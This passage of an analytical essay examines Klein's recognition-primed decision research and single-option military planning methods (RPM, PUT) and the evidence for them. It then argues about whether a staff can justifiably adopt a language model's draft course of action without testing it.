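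De Groot found that world-class players didn't examine many more moves than weaker ones. Guillermo Campitelli and Fernand Gobet later found that skilled players do search more and deeper. Both findings may be right if strong players adjust their search to the position. Medvegy and colleagues suggest that an expert may offer only one move when the problem is simple, as in the simplest variant of Klein's model, and list more when it is complex. Raab and colleagues cite earlier work in which expert players changed how they searched according to the type of position, while less experienced players tended not to.

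There is a hint of the same thing in handball. Hinz (2023) found no difference in decision time between elite and amateur players in one comparison, but elite players took longer in another, on the court.

Strong players use the time for something like Klein's mental simulation. In a study that The Chess Drum describes, the psychologists Cowley and Byrne gave players six balanced positions with no obvious next move and asked them to think aloud. Cowley then checked their analysis against the chess program Fritz 8. Novices concentrated on replies that would suit their plan and persuaded themselves to choose bad moves. Masters looked for the reply that would ruin their plan, and they usually recognized when a move would weaken their position. A master therefore starts with a better first idea and is also more likely to notice if it is bad.

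Recognition itself can cause the mistake. Chess players call this the Einstellung effect. ChessBase's *Psychological warfare and Einstellung effect* (2014) describes how a familiar pattern can lead players to miss a better solution. To study it, researchers have built positions that resemble a well-known checkmate but contain a small change that makes the mate impossible, with the best move elsewhere on the board. A commander who has taken two bridges by fording the river upstream might have the same trouble at a third, where the ford looks right but the far bank is too steep to climb.

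This evidence limits what the operations officer can conclude from the theory. An expert's first option can be good enough to act on when there is no time for anything else, but that doesn't mean an expert with ten hours until dawn would stop there. The chess players who had more time mostly used the extra time.

### Two conditions for skilled intuition

We can use chess ratings to judge whose first moves to trust, but officers don't have ratings. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) offer a way to judge intuition without them. The two expected to disagree, since Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgement goes wrong and Klein much of his showing how well it can work, but they mostly agreed.

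Both accept Herbert Simon's definition of skilled intuition as recognition, and two conditions follow from it:

1. The environment must have high validity. There must be stable relationships between cues that people could identify and what happens next, or between those cues and the results of possible actions.
2. The person must have had an adequate opportunity to learn those relationships, through long practice with feedback that is quick and clear.

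Firefighting meets the first condition fairly well. A building that is about to collapse probably gives early signs, even if the captain can't say what they are. Predicting share prices doesn't meet it, because traders would already have acted on any public information that reliably predicted a price. Long-term political forecasting doesn't meet it either. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's finding that experienced experts forecast no better than untrained newspaper readers, and they think more practice wouldn't have helped the experts because the events were too complex to forecast.

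High validity doesn't require certainty. A good poker player loses many hands, but she can learn which bets are favourable because the odds are stable.

The second condition can fail even where the first holds. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper whose structural supports have lost their heat shielding. Heat weakens steel predictably, but the crew has never had a chance to learn what that looks like. The commander at the burning oil tank, who had years of service but did not know what to do, was in much the same position.

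People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and, because he didn't wash his hands, gave them the disease, so his intuitions kept coming true. Similarly, a commander who abandons a hill because she expects the enemy to take it could wrongly conclude that her judgment was sound when the enemy occupies it.

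Experiments support the emphasis on experience in the particular task. *When should I trust my gut?* (2012) describes two laboratory studies, one on basketball and one on telling genuine designer handbags from fakes. In both, intuition did better relative to analysis among people who knew the subject well than among people who did not.

### Expertise can be uneven

A person can meet the conditions for some tasks in a job but not for others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the rule. Auditors, for example, may judge accounts receivable well but signs of fraud much less well. Even in chess, players do markedly better in positions from the openings they specialise in than in positions from openings they don't play.

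The psychologist James Shanteau reviewed research on many occupations and sorted them by whether experienced people performed well. Test pilots, livestock judges and photo interpreters did, while stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts did not. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. The battalion's intelligence officer does both kinds of work, so he may reliably spot a dug-in vehicle in an aerial photograph and still be poor at predicting whether the enemy commander will defend the ford.

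Kahneman and Klein say that professionals and their observers both find it hard to tell where real skill ends, and reputation isn't enough to establish it. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler prefer to define expertise by superior performance that a person can reproduce, and they warn against defining it by how the person reasons. Settling quickly on one option, as Klein's fire commanders did, therefore doesn't prove skill.

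### Why confidence doesn't help

Kahneman and Klein say that a good first idea feels the same as a bad one. Whether an answer comes from skill or from a crude mental shortcut, it simply appears, and the person can't observe where it came from.

They add that confidence often reflects how consistent the available information is, regardless of its quality. Suppose the lieutenant colonel has three reports that the ford is clear. If all three come from one drone flight at noon, they will match, and she will probably feel surer than she would with one report, although she has learned nothing more.

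Kahneman had encountered the problem as a young man in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training. After watching a candidate in field tests and interviewing him, he felt sure he could predict how the man would perform. The training school's statistics showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value. Even knowing this, he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

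Klein is more optimistic about the people he has studied. Weather forecasters and engineers, who get clear feedback and face consequences for their errors, often refuse to judge matters outside their field. Experts can also notice that a situation is abnormal, as the captain did in the hot, quiet house. Kahneman and Klein reconcile this with their warning by arguing that experts can be good at detecting when a situation breaks a pattern, but that even they aren't good at detecting when their own judgement has a weak basis.

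### Where warfare belongs

Kahneman and Klein describe warfare, like poker, as both highly valid and substantially uncertain. The best moves "reliably increase the potential for success" without guaranteeing it. This supports the case for quick decisions, because a commander can in principle learn to have good first ideas. If war were like the stock market, no amount of experience would justify trusting those ideas.

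But they say this in a single bullet point of their conclusions and offer no evidence for it there. The claim is also very broad, given that they think expertise is usually uneven. How far a machine gun can fire across a river is highly predictable. Predicting what a foreign government will do six months after the crossing is more like making the political forecasts that Tetlock's experts got wrong. A battalion's plan for one night is closer to the predictable end, though it still depends on an enemy who is trying to deceive the people reading the cues.

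The second condition is probably the harder one for officers. Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate that chess masters need 10,000 hours to acquire their skill, but few officers have commanded a battalion in many real battles. A poker player can see the result of a bet within minutes, whereas when an attack succeeds it can be hard to tell whether the plan was good or the defenders were weak. Exercises can supply some of the missing practice, provided officers learn soon afterwards which of their judgements were wrong.

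The lieutenant colonel has timed dozens of night marches, so she may have excellent reasons to trust her estimate of how long a company takes to march upstream in the dark. If she has never planned a crossing against a defended bank and seen the result, her first idea for taking the bridge may still be good, but her rank and certainty are little evidence that it is.

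## Has single-option planning worked for military staffs?

A commander's good first idea is not yet a plan that several hundred people can carry out. The staff still has to find trucks, tell the artillery when to fire and write the plan down. In 1999 Schmitt and Klein proposed the Recognitional Planning Model (RPM), a way for a staff to do this work around a single course of action. A Swedish officer soon built a second method on it. Armies have tried both, so there is some evidence of what happens when a whole staff plans this way, but most of it comes from the methods' designers.

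### The trouble with three options

In *RPD*, a memoir of his work on the subject, Schmitt recalls learning the military decision-making process as a new Marine lieutenant in 1981 and wondering how he was supposed to score three courses of action in the middle of a firefight. Later, on a battalion staff, a major told him how staffs really came up with the three. They wrote the plan they wanted, a rough opposite to make it look good, and a third so odd that nobody would choose it. They usually presented the plan they wanted between the other two. This time the commander picked the odd one because he thought it would surprise the enemy, and the battalion did badly in the exercise.

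Schmitt accepts that a staff needs some procedure to coordinate its work, but he objects that the MDMP is built around a way of deciding that experienced people don't use.

### The RPM, stage by stage

The commander begins by working out what the mission requires while thinking of a COA. Schmitt and Klein saw planners do this and think it helps, because planners learn what the problem is by trying out a solution. Instructors often teach otherwise, warning planners not to start on COAs until they have finished analysing the mission. At the river, the lieutenant colonel may think of the ford as soon as she sees the map. When she asks whether one company is enough to take the bridge from behind, she may realise that she doesn't know whether the headquarters above wants the bridge intact. She can do this alone or with a few trusted advisers, but Schmitt and Klein advise against involving more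 than five or six people.

She might have a tentative decision by half past six, which would come near the end of planning under the MDMP. Her company commanders can then start preparing, and the staff has the rest of the evening to improve one scheme.

In the second stage the staff tests the COA and operationalises it, breaking it into tasks for particular units. For example, the staff checks whether there are enough trucks to get the company to the ford, and works out which guns will fire on the near bank and when. The commander may leave this to the staff or do some of it herself. Schmitt and Klein watched a regimental commander divide up the helicopters and fire support with his battalion commanders before handing the details to his staff.

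Wargaming comes next. Under the MDMP, a staff usually plays three COAs of its own against the enemy's most likely one. Under the RPM, it plays its single COA against several enemy ones, if it has time. The defenders might stay at the bridge, move a platoon to the ford or blow up the bridge. Both approaches may take three games, but the RPM gives the battalion a much better idea of what could go wrong with the plan it is going to use. If the COA does well enough against each enemy action, it becomes the plan, and the staff doesn't compare it with other COAs.

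The last stage is writing the order, most of which should exist by then. Schmitt and Klein describe how a four-officer planning cell in an Army division changed an existing plan and produced a new order in 35 minutes, correcting the plan while writing it down.

In practice, staffs move back and forth between these stages. If the staff finds that it can't supply the ford plan, the commander needs a new COA. If somebody thinks of a better scheme at nine o'clock, the commander can accept it, change it, reject it or have the staff develop it alongside the first. The RPM therefore allows a second option, but that option has to be better than a plan the staff has been improving for hours.

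Critics point out that a staff with only one COA loses a lot of time if that COA fails late. Schmitt and Klein reply that it is still quicker to develop one, reject it and develop another than to develop several and compare them. Simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose each COA takes an hour to develop and test, and each has a one in three chance of failing, whatever happens to the others. A staff that stops at its first success needs on average

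1 / (1 − 1/3) = 1.5 hours

Suppose a staff takes an hour to develop and test each course of action (COA). A staff that develops three before choosing needs three hours, plus time to compare them. A staff that develops one at a time and adopts the first that works needs only three hours even if its first two fail. This advantage shrinks if a headquarters has enough people to develop three COAs at once. A staff that adopts its first COA also never learns whether its second would have been better.

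### Who thinks of the COA

This saving depends on the first course of action usually being decent, so it matters who thinks of it. Schmitt and Klein want the commander to do so, as the most experienced person in the headquarters. They object that existing procedures have subordinates produce the options, so that the commander, the best planner present, only chooses among them.

Schmitt and Klein support this with a finding that a commander could produce better options than his staff, and "in a fraction of the time". The finding comes from a 1996 report on a Marine regimental command post, which Klein's firm wrote under a Navy contract. Schmitt and Klein don't say how many commanders the researchers observed, who judged the options or how big the difference was. The Swedish officer and psychologist Peter Thunholm (2000), in *Ett steg mot en föreskrivande modell för militärt taktiskt beslutsfattande*,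 gives the same finding as a reason for commanders to lead, citing Schmitt and Klein. The finding is plausible, because a regimental commander has usually served much longer than the captains and majors on the staff. But both methods rely on it, and the evidence for it seems to come from a single contract report.

Thunholm also gives reasons for involving the commander in planning that don't require her ideas to be better. A commander in a real operation would hardly want to stay out of interpreting the mission. If she is elsewhere and the planners send her their interpretation over a computer network, she may not fully understand it. She also has to believe in the plan strongly enough to inspire her subordinates and keep going when it runs into trouble.

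### Plans that never failed a wargame

Schmitt and Klein never saw a wargame lead a staff to reject a course of action. They attribute this to the staff finding serious flaws earlier, while working out the details, so a bad plan is unlikely to reach the wargame. They conclude that wargaming is mostly useful for learning and rehearsal, in which people discover where their tasks conflict and what they will do if the enemy surprises them.

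Earlier analysis may have weeded out the bad plans, but then staffs should often have rejected plans at that stage. Schmitt and Klein report that staffs rarely threw out their initial course of action altogether, and that most needed only some alterations. So either the first plans were usually sound, or the staffs didn't test them hard enough at any stage. A major who has spent three hours on his colonel's idea may not try hard to defeat it. To tell which explanation is correct, someone has to find out whether the surviving plans were good.

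### Two weeks at Fort Leavenworth

In 2003 the Army's Battle Command Battle Laboratory at Fort Leavenworth ran a two-week trial of the RPM. It assembled a brigade staff of retired senior officers and serving officers from Army laboratories. The staff trained for two days, with two practice runs, and then used the method for five days. They planned a series of offensive operations in a scenario set around the Caspian Sea, and spent a day planning a stability and support mission. Researchers observed them, gave them questionnaires and interviewed the key participants.

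The participants estimated that the RPM took at least 30 percent less time than the MDMP would have. Most liked it from the start, and their comments became more favourable each day. Many said they were only doing what they had always done. Several remembered putting up with poor plans started by inexperienced staff officers, and thought twenty minutes of the commander's time at the beginning was better than ten hours of repairs later. They worried most about rushing through mission analysis to get to the course of action, and wanted to bring back some of the MDMP's tools for the analysis.

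The trial had no control group planning the same missions with the MDMP, so the 30 percent is the participants' guess at how the two methods would have compared. They were also comparing plans made by a temporary staff in an exercise with their memories of other staffs and missions. The reported findings were preliminary and included no independent scores for the plans, and the RPM's inventors helped write them up. The trial does show fairly well that experienced officers can learn the method in two days and plan several operations with it.

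British defence researchers also experimented with the RPM in those years. By 2004 the published result was that the method had face validity, meaning it looked right to people who knew the work. Face validity doesn't measure whether the British staffs planned faster or better. Thunholm cites an earlier British study by Raphael Pascual and Simon Henderson, which found that officers used various strategies, most often ones similar to Klein's.

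The RPM didn't replace the MDMP. Schmitt writes that it attracted a little attention at Fort Leavenworth but "didn't stand a chance against Big MDMP". He had more success with the underlying theory, which he put into the Marine Corps' 1996 manual on command as "intuitive decision making".

### The Swedish experiments

Sweden produced better evidence. In the Swedish Defence University's *He wants to contribute to improving the work of the Armed Forces* (2021), Thunholm says he couldn't use the planning methods from his officer training in real life because "you never finished in time". He took a degree in psychology to study the problem, and designed Planning Under Time-pressure (PUT) as part of his doctorate.

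In PUT, the commander and staff answer three questions in order. The first is "What must we accomplish?", which the commander answers by drawing the desired situation on a map overlay. The second is "How can we accomplish it?" The staff studies the situation, the commander and planners each use a few pen strokes to sketch whatever schemes come to mind, and they list what success will depend on. The third is "How shall we accomplish it?" The commander develops one scheme into a full plan, the staff plays it against at least one enemy action, and he decides. The staff then writes orders for only the first step of the battle, because the enemy's response will probably change the rest, and prepares for the decisions likely to come later.

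PUT is less strictly a single-option method than the RPM because it encourages planners to sketch several rough ideas. Each sketch takes a few minutes, and planners save time by developing only one. A shorter version, Quick PUT, leaves out the sketching.

Thunholm planned to test PUT against the Swedish Army's existing method, which had 21 steps before order writing and required staffs to develop at least three COAs of their own. The plan was to test about 30 army officers individually in 2000 and whole staffs in 2001. *The Planning Under Time pressure model* (Thunholm, 2006) reports two experiments. In both, people using PUT decided significantly faster. Their decisions were equally good on average in the first study and better in the second. They were also more confident in their decisions and felt less time pressure. Division-level planning groups gained about 20 percent in tempo, and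 their plans were somewhat bolder and better suited to the situation than plans made the traditional way.

These experiments had what Fort Leavenworth lacked, a comparison with people using the other method. Still, "no difference in quality" from about 30 officers is weak evidence that the methods are equally good. If half of them used each method, the smallest difference that the study would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting is roughly

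2.8 × √(2/15) ≈ 1.0 standard deviation

That is a large difference, so PUT could have produced noticeably worse plans without the study showing it. The second experiment makes this less likely, since its difference favoured PUT. A plan's quality is also hard to define. Before the experiments, Thunholm wrote that researchers didn't agree on what makes a tactical decision good, and he used his own judgement to propose six criteria, including originality, clarity about the goal and speed. In his slides, he calls the later quality measure objective but doesn't explain it. He was also testing his own method.

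The most revealing result may be that ninety percent of participants committed to a COA before the method prescribed. Thunholm's slides from a 2001 talk, *Beslutsprocesser i tidskritiska tillämpningar*, add that between 15 and 50 percent had already decided while they were still analysing the situation, and compare this with Klein's model. If many of the officers using the traditional method had a favourite before they had drawn up three COAs, the experiments compared developing one COA with developing one and then writing up two more, rather than with choosing among three. That would explain why PUT was faster and why the extra options didn't produce better plans.

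Sweden adopted PUT, but at lower levels than Thunholm intended. He designed it mainly for brigades and divisions. In 2006 it was the only tactical method the defence college taught army and navy officers. By 2021, according to the Swedish Defence University, the army, navy and air force were using it at platoon level. *Rethinking Military Planning for Modern Warfare* (Wallin, 2024) also describes it as a method for the lower tactical levels. Wallin, a lieutenant colonel on the Swedish army staff, wants larger headquarters to use a version of it against a strong enemy, with commanders thinking aloud among trusted advisers. He would keep analytical planning for tasks such as allocating supplies in a long campaign or finding an opening in a stalemate.

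### Committing early without expertise

An older American study, Lussier's *Early Decisions and Concurrent Option Comparison in Problem Solving Groups* (1992), separates early commitment from expertise because its participants had no particular experience with the sort of problem they were given. Groups of Army captains worked on a planning problem called VARWARS. With a fixed budget, each group had to buy training devices, decide where in the country to put them, hire people to run them and divide the training among Army units. A scoring system graded every solution.

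In the first experiment, 73 groups had about five hours. Some received no special instructions, while others had a member whose job was to make the group list and compare several courses of action (COAs), with varying amounts of guidance. In the second, 33 groups had to name three skeleton COAs and choose one within an hour and a half. They then spent two hours developing it and about half an hour looking for mistakes.

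| Condition | Groups | Groups that identified several COAs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 19 | 1 of 19 | 345 |
| Low help with comparing | 16 | 8 of 16 | 296 |
| Medium help | 19 | 7 of 18 with records | 320 |
| High help | 19 | 12 of 19 | 275 |
| Early decision | 33 | All required to | 434 |

Pressing groups to compare options didn't improve their solutions. The differences among the first four rows weren't statistically significant, but the early-decision groups did significantly better than the groups left to themselves. None of the early-decision groups' plans failed completely, compared with 16 percent of plans in the first experiment.

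This is the best evidence that committing early can help even people who can't recognise the situation. Lussier argues that a definite scheme, even an inadequate one, gives a group something to improve. He suggests using the method when a plan has many connected parts and small errors can ruin it, a description that fits a river crossing well.

But the captains considered three rough options first, much as in PUT, and spent far longer improving the chosen one than choosing it. Lussier also ran the two experiments separately, so the schedule and the half hour for finding mistakes may account for some of the gain. And the problem included no enemy trying to make the captains' training devices fail.

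### Can officers recognise a battle?

The first weakness Thunholm listed for the Recognition Planning Model (RPM) is that military decision makers have few chances to learn to recognise real situations. Kahneman and Klein's second condition for trusting intuition is adequate opportunity to learn, and the lack of it is a direct problem for the RPM because the method relies on the commander's first idea.

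Schmitt's answer is to give officers more experience of other kinds. He promoted tactical decision games, short exercises in which an officer is given a sketched situation and decides what to do. The Marine Corps still uses them widely. Commanders can probably learn a lot about ground, distances and timing from these games, but how much they learn about a real enemy depends on how realistically someone plays the enemy.

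The participants at Fort Leavenworth raised a related problem: a commander may face an unfamiliar kind of mission, such as a stability operation. The RPM's defenders admit that her plans will then be worse, but say that so will those of a staff using the MDMP. The RPM also lets the staff analyse the mission thoroughly and suggest a COA if the commander can't think of one. The defenders argue that a good plan depends on understanding the situation correctly, and that listing three options doesn't provide that understanding.

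In terms of the earlier two-scheme example, they argue that novelty lowers both p, the chance that the better scheme comes to mind first, and r, the chance of choosing correctly in a comparison. That is reasonable, but p and r needn't fall equally. A lieutenant colonel who has never run a stability operation may have a captain who has, and she can learn from his objections to a plan even if her own first idea is no better than chance. The Fort Leavenworth commander asked his staff for expertise when part of his COA ran into trouble, once in an offensive operation and once in the support mission. Nobody has shown that either method works better in novel situations, and one day of planning at Fort Leavenworth could not have shown this.

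### Fixation and groupthink

A staff that adopts its commander's idea may stop noticing evidence against it, and subordinates may keep quiet about their doubts because the idea is the commander's. Thunholm thought the RPM did nothing to prevent either problem. His 2000 paper cites research in which people found better tactical solutions if they waited before settling on one interpretation of the situation.

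PUT therefore includes precautions. A small separate group can interpret the mission without seeing the first group's work. In the wargame, someone who didn't help write the plan should play the enemy, and another officer can be assigned to question it. The staff at Fort Leavenworth used a different precaution, the pre-mortem, in which planners imagine that their plan has failed and explain why.

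A staff required to compare several options may still settle on one too early. Fallesen, Carter and colleagues (1992), in *The Effects of Procedural Structure and Computer Support Upon Selecting a Tactical*, had 14 teams of two officers choose between two courses of action for a division's attack. Thirteen teams reached a conclusion earlier than the Army's procedure called for. Some teams also had to score the options on weighted criteria, and they seemed to adjust the subjective scores until the total agreed with the choice they had already made. Together with the major's advice to the young Schmitt, this suggests that a comparison on paper may come after the decision and have no influence on it.

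However, five of the teams later switched to the other COA. When new orders forced the staff at Fort Leavenworth to change its plan drastically, the observers didn't see the usual reluctance to give up work already done. So staffs can reverse an early choice, at least in an exercise where nobody's career depends on the plan.

Fallesen and colleagues thought teams compared the COAs more sensibly when they looked for a reason one would be infeasible or more likely to fail. Under the RPM, a staff is supposed to do something similar with its single COA. Searching hard for a fatal flaw in one plan probably protects a staff better than scoring that plan in a matrix against two filler options, but only if someone is willing to tell the commander about the flaw.

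### From what planners do to what they should do

The RPM partly describes how experienced staffs already plan, and Thunholm complained that it turns this description into a prescription. Waldenström, Ekenberg and Danielsson (2009) make the same general point in *Threat and Control in Military Decision Making*, that what people do isn't necessarily a good guide to what they should do. They accept Thunholm's finding that formal methods produce no better COAs than intuitive ones under time pressure, but they think this probably means only that nobody has found the right formal method yet.

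Schmitt and Klein openly offer both a description and a prescription. They argue that if staffs ignore the official procedure in operations, teaching it breaks the Army's rule of training as it will fight. This is a good argument against a procedure that nobody follows, but it doesn't show that the skipped steps were useless, since tired people skip useful steps too. In the experiment by Fallesen and colleagues, teams required to follow the Army's steps justified their choices significantly better than teams allowed to work in their own way. A better justification doesn't guarantee a better plan, but a staff that can explain its choice has at least considered some of the ways it could be wrong.

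Lussier's study of captains is a clearer warning against copying what people do naturally. Groups without special instructions tended to work on one solution and improve it as they went, as Klein would expect, but they did worse than the groups whose instructor made them commit sooner and then check their work.

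## Does the argument carry over from the commander's option to the machine's?

The single-option methods in the last section start from a COA that a commander or planner has thought of. The operations officer at the river got his from a language model, and he wants to start writing orders from it. In February 2026 a contributor to War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site, described seeing staffs do something similar, treating coherent AI recommendations as an acceptable substitute for a decision.

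To see whether Klein's research can justify that, it helps to write out the argument with the step that the officer left unsaid:

1. When an experienced commander considers only one option, it usually works.
2. A staff that adopts a model's first draft also considers only one option.
3. Whatever makes the commander's option work is also present when the staff adopts the draft.
4. So the model's first draft will usually work too.

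Premise 1 is plausible for commanders who have had a real chance to learn from situations like the one they face. Premise 2 is true almost by definition, because the staff sees only one scheme even though the model may have tried several before it answered. So the argument depends on premise 3, and as the argument stands, the only support for that premise is that both cases involve a single option.

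### Why counting options isn't enough

The chess experiment by Klein, Wolf and colleagues shows what is wrong with this. Klein (1997) reports in *Making Decisions in Natural Environments* that 16 skilled players each looked at four difficult positions, which produced 64 first moves. Grandmasters had judged only 20 of the 124 legal moves playable, so a legal move picked at random would have been playable about one time in six. Of the skilled players' 64 first moves, 41 were playable, or nearly two in three.

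The random mover and the skilled player each consider exactly one move, but the skilled player does about four times as well, so the number of options considered can't explain the difference. If considering only one option were enough to justify adopting a machine's draft, it would also justify adopting a plan chosen at random.

Beginners also often decide without comparing options. Klein (1993), in *Decision Making in Action*, reports that inexperienced fire commanders relied on recognition at 46 percent of their decision points, compared with 58 percent for experienced commanders in the same study. Tank platoon cadets in their first ten days of training did so at 42 percent. These figures cover only non-routine decisions, and the coders counted any sign of a comparison as analysis. Even so, the gap between experts and beginners is fairly small, and the cadets' use of recognition is not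 a reason to trust their plans.

Klein attributes the commanders' success to recognition, which gave them the option, and mental simulation, which let them test it. They considered only one option as a result, since a commander whose first idea passes the test has little reason to look for a second.

In the 1993 chapter, Klein warned that the approach can fail when people lack the experience to think of an effective action first, can't simulate it well enough to find the pitfalls, or settle for an adequate answer when they need the best one. He didn't want the recognition-primed process taught as a procedure, because it describes what people already do. He wanted training to improve their ability to recognise situations and simulate options. In 1997 he acknowledged that the model doesn't cover teams, which also makes it harder to apply to a staff.

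### The two cases compared

The table compares a ford plan the lieutenant colonel thinks of herself with one her staff takes from a model and adopts as written.

| | Her own plan | The machine draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who read the situation? | The commander | The people whose reports went into the prompt, and the model working from their text |
| Where did the option come from? | Patterns she has learned | The model's training and the prompt |
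| Did expectancies come with it? | Yes, if she recognised the situation | Only if the draft lists them |
| Who simulated it? | The commander, if she had doubts | Possibly the model, but nobody on the staff |
| Who notices when events depart from it? | The commander | Whoever checks reports against the draft |
| Who can improvise? | The commander, and anyone who planned with her | People who didn't work out the plan, or the model if they can reach it |

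In Klein's account, the commander's reading of the situation produces the option. A model's draft depends on how much of the situation is described in the text it is given. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes an early system from the Army Research Laboratory, which gave a language model excerpts from doctrine and let the commander enter information about the mission. Newer systems can draw on far more data. The lieutenant colonel also works mostly from other people's reports, so she has less of an advantage over the model than a fire captain standing in front of the building would. But she can ask a scout how he measured the depth of the ford, and she may know that this scout tends to guess. The model has that information only if someone records it or gives the model a way to request it.

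Under Army doctrine, the basic idea should come from the commander. In an article published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, officers who had used AI in a brigade's planning explain that the commander is responsible for framing the problem, choosing the broad approach and accepting risk. The staff does the supporting work, such as comparing options and turning her guidance into orders. The officers think AI should be used only for the staff's work.

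Schmitt and Klein made a similar distinction in 1999. They thought that software could help a staff work out the details of a COA and write the documents, but that planning tools were not suited to generating the COA. They wrote that attempts to generate one by analytical procedure usually gave "sterile, unsatisfactory concepts". They had the knowledge-based systems of the 1990s in mind, and current language models are very different, so their judgment may be out of date. Still, it shows that Schmitt and Klein, who designed the RPM, thought the source of the COA mattered. An officer who cites them in support of a machine's draft is using their work to justify a practice they advised against.

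Expectancies are the easiest item on the list to add. The operations officer could ask the model what the battalion should see at midnight, at two and at four if the plan is based on a correct reading of the situation, and the answer might well be more complete than the lieutenant colonel's own expectations. But she already has hers in mind when a report arrives, and a written list serves the same purpose only if someone keeps it open and checks it through the night. A staff that simply adopts the model's draft hasn't asked for such a list.

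A model that reasons at length may have tested its draft plan. But Klein stresses that the commander evaluates how an action will work in the actual situation, and the model can check its plan only against the situation as its inputs describe it.

The last two rows of the table matter once the company has left. Schmitt and Klein watched headquarters in which one section wrote the plan and another carried it out. Much of the planners' understanding was lost at each handover. The people carrying out the plan often ignored the documents they received because they hadn't taken part in the planning and didn't understand the plan's logic. Those planners were at least nearby, whereas nobody in the building has done the planning when a staff adopts a machine draft unchanged.

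Suppose the ford turns out to be chest-deep at two in the morning. Someone has to decide whether the company should try a kilometre farther upstream, and the answer depends on why the plan sent it upstream and how long the men at the bridge can wait. A model can write a new plan in a minute, faster than any staff, but only if someone tells it what has happened and the connection still works. Richards and Arrington, who favour smaller staffs supported by AI, point out that having several people who can do the same work helps a headquarters survive a severed network link or the loss of a section chief.

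### What weaker testing costs

These differences can affect the outcome in two ways. The first option may be more or less likely to be sound, and the staff may be more or less likely to catch it if it isn't. Let p now stand for the chance that the first option is sound, meaning good enough to carry out, and let s be the chance that testing catches an unsound one. A staff accepts an unsound first option when the option is bad and the test misses it, so

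P(accepting an unsound first option) = (1 − p)(1 − s)

The numbers in this table are invented, and serve only to show how p and s trade off against each other:

| Chance the first option is sound (p) | Chance testing catches an unsound one (s) | Chance of accepting an unsound first option |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 6% |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 16% |
| 0.925 | 0.20 | 6% |
| 0.80 | 0 | 20% |
| 0.94 | 0 | 6% |

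The top row might describe a commander who has a fairly good first idea and tests it properly. If a staff takes an equally good idea from a model but tests it carelessly, it accepts an unsound plan 16 percent of the time, nearly three times as often. To get back to 6 percent without better testing, the model would need p = 0.925, or 7.5 unsound drafts in a hundred compared with the commander's 20. If the staff doesn't test at all, as the operations officer proposed, p must be 0.94.

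Nobody has measured p for battalion commanders. The 41 playable moves out of 64 suggest a p of about 0.64 for skilled chess players in hard positions, so 0.80 may be too high for the commander. With p = 0.64 and s = 0.70, she would accept an unsound plan about 11 percent of the time. The formula also leaves out the time lost when a staff rejects a sound plan by mistake.

A second check should reduce the risk further, but how much depends on whether it misses the same unsound plans as the first. Suppose each check misses 30 percent of unsound plans. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss only 9 percent (0.3 × 0.3), and the staff will accept an unsound plan 1.8 percent of the time when p is 0.80. If they always miss the same plans, the figure stays at 6 percent. For example, if the model drafts the ford plan from a map with the wrong depth and the operations officer has a second model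 check it against the same map, both models will probably miss the error, but a soldier who measures the depth with a pole won't.

This applies to people as well, so the comparison doesn't entirely favour the commander. In the 1993 chapter, Klein discusses an Israeli general who had to decide what to do about an unidentified plane that had seemed about to land and then turned away to the west. The general tried to imagine why a legitimate pilot would do that. He couldn't, so he concluded that the flight wasn't legitimate and had it forced down. It was a lost Libyan airliner, and more than a hundred people died. Klein finds it hard to name a better strategy even in hindsight. But the general tested his reading with the same imagination that had produced it, and the true explanation didn't occur to him either time.

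Someone else may notice a flaw that the person who proposed a plan has missed. At a large forest fire, the managers had decided to move crews along a key road when a staff member noticed that a slight change in the wind could bring the fire across it, so they switched to a less convenient road. Similarly, a lieutenant colonel might catch more flaws in a model's ford plan than in her own, because she has no attachment to it and thinks of different things than the model does. In that case, s would be higher for the machine's draft.

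There are also reasons to expect a lower s. *AI for Military Decision-Making*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warns that language models can present wrong information confidently, invent justifications and make users more willing to accept bad recommendations. Reading the draft first may also affect what occurs to the person checking it. Kahneman and Klein describe asking people whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000. People asked this tend to think of Mercedes and BMWs, and then give much higher estimates than people asked about $30,000, but they confidently deny that the number influenced them. A commander who has just read a persuasive account of a night crossing might similarly think of ways to make it work. Her errors would then start to match the model's, even though she has her own experience to draw on.

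### How the defence could be repaired

The operations officer can give a better reason for trusting the draft than the number of options. Three are worth taking seriously, and each would need different evidence.

He might say that a commander can recognise a good plan even if she would never have thought of it. Kahneman and Klein note that Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov saw patterns that other grandmasters couldn't find on their own but could recognise as valid when led through them. They also mention a test in which people look for one word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket". Few find it quickly, but everyone accepts "sky" when they hear it. The RPM is also a precedent, since it lets the staff propose a COA if the commander doesn't have one. On this view, the commander can still use her experience to test the model's idea, so s stays high.

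The answers in the chess and word examples were right, so the examples show that people can accept good ideas they didn't have, but not how often people reject bad ones, which is what s measures. A commander who approved every plan would also approve all the good ones. To test this defence, researchers could give experienced officers a mixture of sound drafts and drafts with a hidden fatal flaw, set a realistic time limit, and count how many of the flawed drafts the officers reject. They should do the same with flawed plans from colleagues, and with officers who sketch their own plan before seeing the draft. If officers catch about as many flaws in every condition, the results support the defence. If they catch far fewer when a finished draft comes first, the defence fails for the practice the operations officer has in mind. Zhang (2025), in a doctoral dissertation at Munich, calls AI support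 of this kind "recommendation-centric", because the system supplies a complete recommendation and the person takes no part in producing it.

Alternatively, the officer could claim that the model is itself the expert. Then p might be so high that weak testing would be enough, as in the rows of the table where p is above 0.9. But this claim is about the model's record, and it would be just as strong or weak if human commanders always compared ten options, so Klein's finding that they usually consider one does little to support it. Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for skilled intuition are more useful, because we can use them to ask whether the model has learned from a regular environment with good feedback on whether plans succeed.

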